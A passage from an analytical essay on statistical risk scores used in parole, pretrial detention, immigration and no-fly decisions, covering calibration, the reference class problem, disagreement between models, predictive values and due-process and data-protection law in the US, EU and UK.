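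The ICO based its view in 2024 largely on the user guides, which show that a caseworker has to click before anything happens. The new complaint is about how carefully caseworkers consider each recommendation before they click. To assess that, the ICO would need the Home Office's records of which recommendations caseworkers accepted and rejected, and preferably how long they spent on each.

Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but Privacy International's account still gave no outcome in August 2026, a year after the complaint was filed. Critics had threatened the ICO with legal action for ignoring thousands of data protection complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

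IPIC seems to have remained in use. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists it among the AI tools that the government was trialling or using in the immigration system. The group's press release for the study, *New report*, says that officials now routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information about such tools.

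## What a risk score can say about one person

Suppose an agency discloses everything about its tool, and the tool is well calibrated. A man learns that it puts his risk of re-arrest within two years at 10 percent. He can conclude that the police will re-arrest about 100 of every 1,000 people with his score in that time. He still doesn't know whether he will be one of them, and it is hard to say whether he even knows how likely that is.

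When a model gives 1,000 people a 10 percent risk of re-arrest, each of them may have a one-in-ten chance. Or 100 of them may be certain to be re-arrested and the other 900 certain not to be, and the model gives both groups the same score. The arrest records would look the same either way. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) makes the same point about the weather. Nobody could tell from the records whether every day had a 50 percent chance of rain or God had picked the rainy days at random before time began.

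### One man, several rates

The man is 24 and has a steady job. Suppose the 1,000 people with his score divide like this:

| | People | Re-arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, steady job | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Under 30, no steady job | 250 | 55 | 22% |
| 30 or over, steady job | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| 30 or over, no steady job | 250 | 15 | 6% |

The rate for everyone with his score is 10 percent, as predicted. Among them, the rate is 15 percent for those under 30, 6 percent for those with steady jobs, and 8 percent for those under 30 with steady jobs. He belongs to all these groups, and every rate is accurate. If the agency supervises people whose risk is above 9 percent, it will supervise him if it considers his score alone or his score and age, but not if it also considers his job. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

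Using the narrowest group, which gives 8 percent, doesn't settle which rate to use, because the agency could divide that group again by drug use, family or street. Each division would change the rate and leave fewer people to calculate it from. With enough detail, the group would contain only him, and its rate would be either 0 or 100 percent, but nobody would know which until the two years were over. The agency therefore has to choose a larger group, and it can't make that choice from the data alone.

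In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) examined accounts of probability that might give one person a risk of his own and found all of them unsatisfactory. If a probability is a frequency in a long series of cases, the group's rate applies to him only if he matches the others in every relevant respect, and no real person does. If a probability is a degree of belief, the assessor only needs to have no information that sets him apart from the others. A parole officer who knows nothing about a prisoner except his score can reasonably adopt the rate for that score. Once she learns something relevant that the score leaves out, she no longer has that justification. Officials in Louisiana knew that Calvin Alexander was nearly blind and used a wheelchair, but his score did not include either fact.

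Dawid also tried working in the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster who gives everyone a probability by any method and then comparing the forecasts with what happens. Comparing only averages is too easy a test. In a place where it rains every second day, a forecaster can pass by always saying 50 percent, without knowing anything about tomorrow. A stricter test also compares forecasts with outcomes in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved that two forecasters who have the same information and pass all such tests must eventually agree.

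This result is about as close as anyone has come to defining a correct individual risk, but it holds only over an infinite series. A forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people and still pass, so the result does not determine the correct number for any one person. The correct forecasts also depend on what the forecaster knows, so someone with more information about the same people should give different numbers.

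In practice, Dawid would give some trust to a forecaster whose earlier forecasts had passed such tests. More detail about a prisoner makes a forecast more specific but harder to test, so he thinks a law could reasonably limit the assessment to a short list of facts. A prisoner might then appeal because the list left out a fact about his case, but he would have to show that the fact mattered.

One well-known objection to risk scores fails, however. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that estimates for individuals have enormous margins of error, and illustrated this with a card game that a player wins 75 percent of the time. They calculated that the player would win between 74 and 76 percent of 10,000 deals, but gave a range of 12 to 99 percent for a single deal. Dawid rejects this as a misuse of the formula, because the player either wins or loses a single deal, and the chance of winning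 is 75 percent however many deals there are. A risk estimate can likewise be precise even when the person's outcome is uncertain.

### Calibration for some groups but not others

Researchers often recommend calibrating a score separately within racial groups, so that it "means the same thing" for a Black defendant as for a white one. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that this calibration cannot determine what the score means for any particular person, because everyone belongs to more than one group.

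Her example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs at the same 80 percent rate for white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5 percent for men who score 8, 67.5 percent for women, and 70 percent for white women of Emily's age. A judge who had heard that the tool was fair by race would take Emily's risk to be 80 percent, which is probably too high.

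The designers could also calibrate by sex, which would help Emily. Hu points out that they could never calibrate for every group, because for any imperfect tool one can define a group of exactly the people it got wrong, and the scores will not be calibrated in that group. This is true but not a very serious problem, since nobody can identify that group until the outcomes are known. Emily's case is more serious because her sex was on file before the outcome was known.

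Calibration by race is useful despite Hu's argument, because a score that exaggerates the risk of Black defendants is worse than one that does not. But Hu is right that a score which passes this test cannot be taken at face value for each person. Newer methods reduce the problem by calibrating a model on many overlapping groups at once. Even then, as Roth and colleagues note, two models can both pass on all those groups and give many individuals different risk estimates.

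### Making two models agree

Such disagreement between models of about equal overall accuracy is called predictive multiplicity. It makes detaining someone harder for a state to justify, because his lawyer can point to another model, about as accurate, whose score would support release. Roth and colleagues offer a way to use the disagreement to improve both models.

Suppose the prosecution and the defence each have a model that forecasts re-arrest, and they test both on 10,000 past defendants whose records neither side used to build its model. For 1,200 of these people, the prosecution's forecast is higher than the defence's by more than an agreed margin. The prosecution's forecasts for this group average 30 percent, and the defence's average 15 percent. The two sides then find that the police re-arrested 18 percent of the group. Both averages were wrong, but the prosecution's was further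 off, so the prosecution has to lower its forecast for each of the 1,200 by 12 points. The two sides then look for the next large disagreement and repeat the process.

These corrections must eventually bring the models into agreement. When two models' average forecasts for a group are 15 points apart, the true rate must be at least 7.5 points from one of them, so a large disagreement always means that at least one model is wrong. Each correction reduces that model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (counted as 0 or 1). The reduction equals the group's share of all defendants multiplied by the square of the correction, here 0.12 × 0.12², or about 0.0017. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. At that point the models differ by more than the agreed margin for only a small share of people, and each model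 that changed is more accurate than before.

The guarantee covers only agreement between the two models, so both could end up giving every defendant a forecast of 10 percent even though a better-informed model could tell the defendants apart. The two sides also have to accept the same data. If the defence says that re-arrests reflect where the police patrol, comparing the forecasts with more re-arrest data will not settle the argument. Forecasts of 8.5 and 9.5 percent may also count as agreement, yet fall on opposite sides of a 9 percent threshold.

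Another difficulty is the amount of data required. Roth and colleagues discuss models that agree to within 1 percentage point for 99 percent of people. In their proof, the number of fresh records needed grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), where ε is the margin and α is the share of people on whom the models still disagree. In this example, that is tens of billions of records, more than there are people alive. This is the worst case, and real models may need far fewer. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) applies the method to five datasets, including the COMPAS records from Florida, both to choose between competing models and to reduce their disagreement.

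Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the few people about whom the models still disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever forecast is better for the person. They argue that this would be practical for an agency because there would be few such cases. One version of the method lets outsiders challenge a model, but a challenge succeeds only if it identifies a large group for which the average forecast is wrong, so an error in Kasey's forecast alone would not be enough.

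### Seventy-eight models for Catalonia's prisons

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured how much good models disagree about real prisoners. It studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009. RisCanvi rates a prisoner's risk as low, medium or high, based on 20 facts that the prisoner cannot change and 23 that can change, such as education. Staff use the rating in their evaluations, which judges consider when a prisoner asks for parole. Prosecutors have reportedly cited high scores to oppose release even after staff had lowered the rating and explained why.

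RisCanvi predicts whether someone will go back to prison for a new crime within five years of release. This is a better outcome to predict than re-arrest because a court must impose a sentence, but it is slow to establish. People sometimes return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence, and those returns do not count. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program and refined it until it matched the labels that experts had assigned by hand. The program determined outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as the current tool was trained on.

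Singh and Castillo then collected 78 simple scoring models that were about equally accurate and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts. Even so, when tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019, two models picked at random gave the same result for 91 percent of people on average, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70 percent.

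The models could have disagreed much more. Two models that are each wrong about 35 percent of people will never disagree if they are wrong about the same people, but will disagree about 70 percent of people if their errors don't overlap. Singh and Castillo derived a formula for the lowest possible average agreement among any number of models. For 78 models with an error rate of 35 percent, roughly that of their basic models on the 2019 releases, it gives about 54 percent. Actual agreement was far higher because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the threshold.

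This is only partly reassuring. Earlier studies found more disagreement among models on other data, including COMPAS. Singh and Castillo looked only at simple point-scoring models that met extra conditions, so some other good model might contradict all 78 about a particular prisoner. For about 30 percent of people, the prediction depended on which of the 78 models the prison used.

For those people they propose using the lowest risk that any of the models gives each prisoner, a rule Catalonia has not adopted. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour. The next table applies their published error rates to 1,000 people, of whom 290 will go back to prison, the same proportion as in 2019.

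| | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 46 | 37 | 244 | 55% |
| One basic new model, on average | 241 | 305 | 49 | 44% |
| Lowest risk from 78 models | 200 | 197 | 90 | 50% |

Compared with a single new model, the lowest-risk rule falsely flags 108 fewer people and misses 41 more who will return to prison. Some of that gain probably has little to do with settling disagreements between models. The most recent training data included people who had already reoffended but not those who had stayed out, because their five years were not yet over. This would tend to make the models predict too many returns, which a lenient rule partly corrects. Raising the threshold of a single model might have produced some of the same gain.

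RisCanvi, the current tool, misses most of the people who return to prison, and Singh and Castillo reasonably count that as a failure. But it flags only 83 people in 1,000, while the new system would flag 397 even under favorable assumptions. A prisoner who will never reoffend is much less likely to be flagged by RisCanvi, so whether the new system is an improvement depends on what happens to people once they are flagged.

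Roth and colleagues could recommend generosity because they expected few hard cases, perhaps 1 percent, but in Catalonia the share was closer to a third. The lowest-risk rule also gets more lenient as models are added, because another model can lower a person's minimum but never raise it. Someone therefore has to decide which models are good enough to count.

### The reply that there is no problem

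Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method: someone chooses which facts to consider and applies a rule that turns them into a number. The 24-year-old's four rates would then come from four methods, and there would be no true risk that any of them could get wrong. The agency would only need to choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases it cares about.

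Höltgen supports this with a proof about decisions. Suppose you lose 1 point for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 points for being caught in the rain without one. If the forecasts are calibrated, carrying it whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25 percent will lose you fewer points over the whole period than using any other threshold. You do not need to know the true chance of rain on any particular day, or whether one exists.

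Reasoning from averages suits an agency, which makes thousands of decisions and can add up the results. It is much less useful to the man with the 10 percent score, who will be detained or released once and has no other decisions to offset a bad one. Höltgen acknowledges that people can't count on calibration when they face only a few very serious decisions, so more caution may make sense for a patient than for a doctor who treats many patients.

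The proof also assumes calibration among cases with equal stakes. Jail harms a single mother more than it harms many other defendants, so an agency that accounts for this needs calibrated forecasts for people in her position too. Someone has to choose those groups, and the people affected may disagree with the choice. Höltgen explains well what a probability is, but the practical dispute about which group to put someone in remains.

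### How strong a flag would have to be

If a score is best judged over many decisions, the next thing to ask is how often its flags are right. Pollanen works out how informative a tool must be to reach a given positive predictive value. The calculation is easiest in odds. A 3 percent base rate means odds of 3 to 97, and a flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = likelihood ratio × b / (1 − b)

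For half the flags to be right, the left side must equal 1, so the likelihood ratio must be (1 − b) / b. That is 97/3, or about 32, at a base rate of 3 percent, 19 at 5 percent, and 49 at 2 percent. For three-quarters of the flags to be right at a 3 percent base rate, the ratio must be 97.

At a 3 percent base rate, the tool in the first section's example flagged 1,200 people correctly and 9,700 wrongly. For half of its flags to be correct, the false flags would have to fall to 1,200 with no drop in correct flags.

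Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. The only direct evidence for this estimate is one dataset, the COMPAS data from Broward County, which give a ratio of 4.3 (95 percent interval 3.1 to 5.8). The rest is an inference from AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. A review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and a study of the Public Safety Assessment in one state found 0.64 to 0.66. AUCs in this range usually correspond to likelihood ratios below 5 at the thresholds courts use.

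Pollanen calls the bound a "wall", which is a little strong. The formula is standard probability theory, but the claim that no tool can satisfy it for rare violence rests on present data. A court could also raise the threshold and flag only the most extreme cases, which would normally raise the likelihood ratio. But the tool would then miss most of the people who go on to commit violence.

The base rate may understate how much violence there would be if everyone went free, because it comes from records of released defendants, and judges detain those they consider most dangerous. Pollanen's answer to this reasonable objection is that even doubling the rate to 6 percent would leave a required likelihood ratio of about 16.

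Recalibration gives judges more accurate probabilities, which is useful, but it doesn't make a tool better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. That requires new information. Suppose a tool assigns flagged defendants a 40 percent risk of violence, but only 11 percent go on to commit it. Recalibration changes the 40 to 11 and adjusts the other scores to match, but it keeps everyone in the same order. If the threshold stays at the same point in that order, the tool flags the same people, so its sensitivity, its false positive rate and the ratio between them don't change.

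### Nine people detained for one crime

Pollanen also restates the positive predictive value (PPV) as the "number needed to detain", which is 1 divided by the PPV. If the PPV is 11 percent, as in the first section's example, a court has to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. With the same tool and a base rate of 1 percent, it has to detain 25. He proposes printing this number on the form the judge sees and stating plainly that the flag is right about one time in nine. He would also stop courts from using the label "high risk for violence" to support confident decisions to detain when the PPV is below 20 percent.

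The measure is easy to understand, but it assumes that detention prevents every offence it is meant to prevent and causes none. The number needed to treat, the medical figure it is modelled on, doesn't require that assumption because it compares patients who received a treatment with those who did not. Pollanen cites a study closer to the medical approach. It looked at defendants whose detention depended on which judge they were assigned, and found that releasing them raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. At that rate, a court would have to detain 200 of them to prevent one violent crime. These were borderline cases, not people a tool had flagged, so 200 shouldn't be substituted for the figure of nine, but it does suggest that nine is optimistic for defendants about whom judges disagree.

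Heavy policing can make a risk score less accurate. Many tools count markers such as past arrests and missed court dates, and people in a heavily policed district collect more of these even if they are no more violent than people elsewhere. Pollanen illustrates the effect with a made-up tool that flags anyone with enough of ten markers. In both the heavily policed district and the one it is compared with, 3 percent of people will commit a violent offence, and the tool flags the same share of them.

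| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person who will not offend has a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 57 | 4.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 11% |

The extra markers push many people who will not offend over the threshold, so a flag becomes far less reliable. Unlike a feedback loop, this effect doesn't require retraining, and it appears the first time anyone uses the tool. The effect is smaller if heavier policing also adds markers to people who will offend, because the tool then catches more of them. In Pollanen's example, this narrows the gap in PPV from about sixfold to fivefold.

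The COMPAS data fit this account but do not prove it. Black defendants in Broward County averaged 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. Policing and real differences in past offending may each explain part of the difference. A higher false positive rate does not by itself mean a lower positive predictive value (PPV), because PPV also depends on sensitivity and the base rate in each group.

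### What the law asks for

Pollanen uses 50 percent as a benchmark because it matches "preponderance of the evidence", the American standard of proof that means more likely than not. He offers this as an analogy, and no legal rule requires half of a tool's flags to be right. The Bail Reform Act, which governs detention before trial in federal cases, sets a higher standard by requiring clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. In one survey, federal judges put preponderance at about 55 percent on average and clear and convincing evidence at about 75 percent.

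These detentions are not necessarily unlawful just because 11 percent is below 75 percent. A standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be of a finding, and the finding here is that release would not be safe enough, not that the defendant will commit a violent crime. A judge can be 90 percent sure that a defendant's risk is about 15 percent. Whether a 15 percent risk is too high for release is a different question, and according to Pollanen, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson found in 2018 that American law had no settled answer to it.

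A cost-benefit calculation gives one possible answer. If detention would prevent the crime, it does more good than harm when the probability of the crime is greater than the harm of the detention divided by the harm of the crime. The 50 percent benchmark is correct only if detention is half as bad for the defendant as the crime would be for the victim. Someone who thinks detention is a tenth as bad should accept a threshold of 10 percent. In a later and much fuller analysis of this kind, Mayson and Megan Stevenson concluded that the threshold should be well above 50 percent. In the simple version, this means that detention harms the defendant more than half as much as the crime would harm the victim.

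The benchmark is a fair test of the label "high risk for violence", which most people would take to mean that violence is at least more likely than not. But it cannot show that a detention is illegal or even unjustified.

### Evidence about him, or about people like him

Some critics would object to these detentions even if the flags were usually right. Pollanen cites the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who questions whether statistics about a group can justify punishing one of its members. A standard example in this debate is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 bought a ticket. The organisers pick one spectator and sue him for the ticket price. They have no evidence about him in particular, but there is a 50.1 percent chance that he did not pay. Most people think he should win, and many still think so if only ten of the spectators paid.

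One explanation is that the evidence would be the same if he had bought a ticket. A witness who says she saw him on the fence, by contrast, would probably have said something else if he had come in through the gate. On this view, many risk factors are like the ticket count. A prisoner's age at first arrest, for example, is the same whether or not he will offend again. Another explanation concerns respect. A person can choose to act differently from others with his record, and a state that confines him because of what they did treats his choice as already made.

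The reply is that all evidence rests on generalisation. We believe a witness who saw something clearly in daylight because such witnesses are usually right. A psychologist who interviews a prisoner is comparing him with other prisoners, and Dawid points out that professionals are often very confident in such judgments with little reason. Pollanen's bound applies to these judgments too, since a judge's hunch also has a likelihood ratio. If courts banned statistics, they would still rely on generalisations, but nobody would know how often those were wrong.

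The reply seems right for predictions, because nobody can witness a crime that has not happened. Even evidence as personal as a threat matters because people who make threats are more likely than others to commit the threatened acts. A state that refused to reason from groups to individuals could not quarantine anyone or detain anyone as dangerous. Some critics would welcome an end to such detention, but Spanish law, according to Singh and Castillo, requires a report containing a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour as release approaches.

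But the critics can accept generalisations and still insist that officials consider each person individually, and the reply does not address this more modest demand. Dawid's analysis supports the demand, because an official who has relevant information about someone should not rely on a cruder average that ignores it. Louisiana's parole board could consider every prisoner individually until 2024, and Colorado's child protection teams did so whenever they weighed a score against the details of a new allegation.

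The reply also doesn't show that a low probability of harm is enough to justify detention. If eight of every nine people in detention would have harmed nobody, the state is confining those eight to protect others. It may sometimes be entitled to do that, as when it quarantines people in an epidemic, but jail is a much heavier burden than two weeks at home. And if the police have recorded crime more closely in one district than in another, that district's residents will be overrepresented among the people detained who would have harmed nobody.

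## Notice, reasons and appeal

Even a well-calibrated score flags many people who would have done nothing wrong. American courts usually begin with Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 case about disability benefits, when deciding how much notice and opportunity to respond the state owes them.

### The test from Mathews v. Eldridge

Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that he seemed to have recovered. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability, but it stopped the payments. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he sued because he thought the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

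Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should weigh three things:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much more procedure would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

The court ruled against Eldridge because he would receive all the withheld benefits if he won a later hearing, and because the decision about his disability benefits depended mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on. Justice Brennan thought the majority was guessing about how well disabled workers could cope. While Eldridge waited, he lost his house to foreclosure and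 his furniture to repossession, and his family was sleeping in one bed.

Powell also wrote that the risk of error should be judged across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This standard disadvantages someone like Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind prisoner in Louisiana, whose score may have been wrong for unusual reasons. But it makes a tool's overall error rate relevant evidence, which helps anyone challenging a tool that is usually wrong.

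Error rates are hard to interpret, though. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that at one stage of appeal, officials reversed up to 58.6 percent of the decisions people challenged. The government preferred a figure of 3.3 percent, the share of all decisions reversed. Powell gave neither figure much weight. People could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence available then. The Israeli quarantine appeals were similarly ambiguous. The ministry released more than half the people who called to appeal, but a much smaller share of everyone it had confined.

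### Applying the test to a recommendation to detain

Suppose ICE arrests a man, its program recommends detention without bond, and a supervisor agrees. Nobody shows the man his scores, and he will wait weeks to see an immigration judge. His lawyer asks for a copy of the program's summary and a hearing within days.

The strongest part of the man's case is that he stands to lose his liberty. No later payment can restore weeks in jail the way back pay could restore Eldridge's benefits. A court might still give his liberty less weight than a citizen's, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that Congress may impose rules on non-citizens that would be unacceptable for citizens (Chugh, *Risk Assessment Tools*, 2022).

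The risk of error is considerable. The officer who collects the facts also makes the first decision and, according to Chugh, has a good deal of discretion over which details to enter. ICE's program also contained the coding mistake about protection orders, which a lawyer who had the summary might have noticed. In New York, judges granted bond to many people who reached a full hearing, though those people may have had stronger cases than the rest.

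The government has a real interest in making sure people attend their hearings and do not hurt anyone. But the program already produces the summary, so handing it over would cost almost nothing. A hearing within days would cost much more because it needs judges and courtrooms. The test therefore strongly supports disclosing the summary and probably supports a faster hearing, though judges could reasonably disagree about how fast.

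ICE could also argue for deference, because Powell told courts to give substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their own procedures are fair. That deference made sense for an agency that showed people their files and invited replies, but it is harder to justify for ICE, which hid its scoring and changed it to suit its enforcement policy.

The test also governs only procedure. A court could order ICE to hand over the summary and hold a hearing but leave the 14 flight points for a recent illegal entry unchanged.

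### How sure the state has to be

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had asked a Texas court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court held that due process requires the state to show by clear and convincing evidence that the person is mentally ill and dangerous. This is a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence, which is usual in civil cases. The Court did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric judgments are so uncertain that a state might never meet that standard. This reasoning is uncomfortable, since unreliable forecasts would normally be a reason for more caution about locking people up.

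In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception to the rule, allowing indefinite commitment on a preponderance of the evidence for people acquitted of a crime by reason of insanity. The court reasoned that such a person has already committed a criminal act and could seek release at a hearing within 50 days. Neither case settles how probable future harm has to be, and the question is just as unsettled for pretrial detention.

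### Forecasts behind the No Fly List

The United States No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the country. Officials choose the names from intelligence reports, without a statistical score, but they are still making a forecast. To list someone, they need only a "reasonable suspicion" that the person poses a threat of terrorism.

Ten people sued in 2010 after they were unable to board flights. At the time, a traveller who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the No Fly List. A district court ruled in 2014 that this violated due process. The government then changed the procedure and told several plaintiffs they were not on the list. A listed traveller who asks can now learn his status and which criterion he meets, and sometimes get a summary of the evidence. He can reply in writing to the head of the Transportation Security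 Administration (TSA) and then go to court.

Four American citizens stayed on the list and continued the case. The government alleged, among other things, that some of them had trained with militants in Somalia, which they disputed. According to the ACLU (2019), whose lawyers represented them, none had ever been charged with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

In *Kashem v. Barr*, Fisher (2019), writing for a federal appeals court, ruled against the men who had challenged their listing. The men had argued that the listing criteria were too vague because they depended on predicting crimes. Fisher answered that the Supreme Court had long accepted such predictions, for example in decisions to detain juveniles before trial. The men also argued that the government should need clear and convincing evidence, as in *Addington*, because the reasonable suspicion standard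 lets officials list someone they think is probably not a threat.

Fisher admitted that the government had found no case in which such a low standard justified such a serious and indefinite loss of liberty. But the plaintiffs had found no case that required the higher standard for a ban on flying. He sided with the government because Congress had told the TSA to stop people who "may be" a threat, and he thought this was a reasonable choice about who should bear the risk of mistakes.

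Two experts had testified that they knew of no method that could reliably predict terrorism. Fisher mentioned them in a footnote and still found the procedures adequate. The arithmetic in Pollanen shows why such prediction is so hard. If one traveller in 10,000 were a real threat, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to be right half the time. A suspicious trip abroad is surely not that strong, though good intelligence about one person, such as proof that he had joined an armed group, might be.

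The ruling gives future plaintiffs more on disclosure. A listed person is normally entitled to all the reasons for the listing and to the evidence itself, including anything in his favour. The government may withhold material only if it is classified, truly affects national security, and cannot be shared in a limited way, such as by summarising it or showing it to a lawyer with security clearance.

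None of this helped the four men. The government had told one of them only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen. The judges read the secret file and decided that he could not safely be told more. For the others, they held that any failure to disclose made no difference, because seeing more would not have helped the men undermine the case for listing them. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because judges cannot easily know what a man would have said about evidence he has never seen.

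The decision is also narrow. Fisher left open whether someone else might be entitled to a live hearing, or to a milder restriction than a complete ban. He did not decide whether the four men belonged on the list, because that challenge had to start in a court of appeals.

### A secret score at sentencing

A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS risk score when sentencing him to prison. Loomis could see the score but not how the program had calculated it, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy, that it made his sentence depend on a group instead of on him, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

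The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). According to Chugh, the court reasoned that Loomis could verify the information behind his score because it came from public records and his own answers to 21 questions. It also found that his sentence was still an individual one because the score had not determined it, and that counting his sex made the prediction more accurate.

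The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing the score to carry warnings, including one that the method is secret. But a judge who has read "high risk" may give it more weight than he admits or realises, and a defendant has no way to find out.

Other courts have ruled on narrower points. In 2020 a Nevada appeals court held that a parole board had violated a prisoner's rights by revoking his parole without telling him about its new risk tool or the tool's results. The ruling requires notice but does not restrict the tool itself. In *Holland v. Rosen* (2018), Holland complained that he could not choose money bail over home detention and an electronic tag, so the court had little reason to examine how well New Jersey's Public Safety Assessment predicted anything. Chugh therefore reads too much into the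 case when citing it as establishing that the state's use of the assessment satisfies due process.

### Four things to dispute

Loomis could dispute his answers to the questionnaire, but not what the program made of them. A person facing a risk score may want to dispute any of four things: the input data, the inference from them, the threshold, or the policy that attaches a consequence. In Alexander's case they would be:

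- whether he really broke parole decades ago, as his record states;
- whether that still says anything about a nearly blind man of 70;
- whether a moderate rating is high enough to matter;
- whether any rating should stop a prisoner from asking for parole.

Most appeals can dispute only the input data. An Israeli who rang the hotline could say she had been at home, but could not argue that sharing a building with a patient was poor evidence of infection. A listed traveller can deny that he went to a training camp. Officials can check such claims one at a time without admitting a fault in the system.

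Disputing an inference means presenting facts that the model left out, which can greatly change the estimated risk. For example, a flagged defendant with an 11 percent chance of committing a violent offence might show that he has finished a treatment programme. If finishing the programme is three times as common among otherwise similar people who do not commit a violent offence as among those who do, his risk falls to about 4 percent.

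Showing that the model is wrong about a whole group is much harder, because it takes the outcomes of many cases, which usually only the agency has. An immigration judge who decides a case afresh can avoid the problem by ignoring the score. That may free the detainee, but the next person with the same facts will get the same score.

Thresholds and policies are even harder to challenge in an individual appeal, because the official hearing it usually has to apply them. The plaintiffs in *Kashem* did challenge the reasonable-suspicion threshold, but they lost after years of litigation.

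### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A separate directive has a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

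The obvious way around the prohibition is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had nobody to question, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how the score worked.

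The same reasoning might apply to a public body whose staff almost never reject a recommendation, as ICE's officers almost never rejected recommendations to detain. But the case concerned private contracts. A person would also have to show how heavily the officials relied on the score, and the agency keeps the records needed to do so.

In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides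 what she may see.

This goes further than *Loomis* because it covers the inference as well as the inputs, but it does not entitle anyone to proof that the inference is sound. For example, a man could learn that he would have passed if he had been five years older and still not know whether age predicts anything.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if objective and verifiable facts already link the person to it.

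The word "solely" limits the ban considerably, and so does its restriction to predictions about committing a crime. Predictions about infection, child removal or missed immigration appointments fall outside it. Pasco's list was about crime, but its sheriff could have argued that arrests are objective facts, or that a points table written by hand is not AI. He would have had more trouble defending the points given for suspicions.

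The ban has applied since February 2025. For many other policing and migration tools, including some that assess risk, the Act instead sets duties such as keeping logs, testing accuracy and ensuring human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on them should check the dates in the current text.

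Britain kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general prohibition except for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, ask for human review and contest the result. Police can set these safeguards aside for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision soon afterwards.

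The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office, whose caseworkers click to accept each recommendation, raises a similar question. The *SCHUFA* ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

### Something definite to rebut

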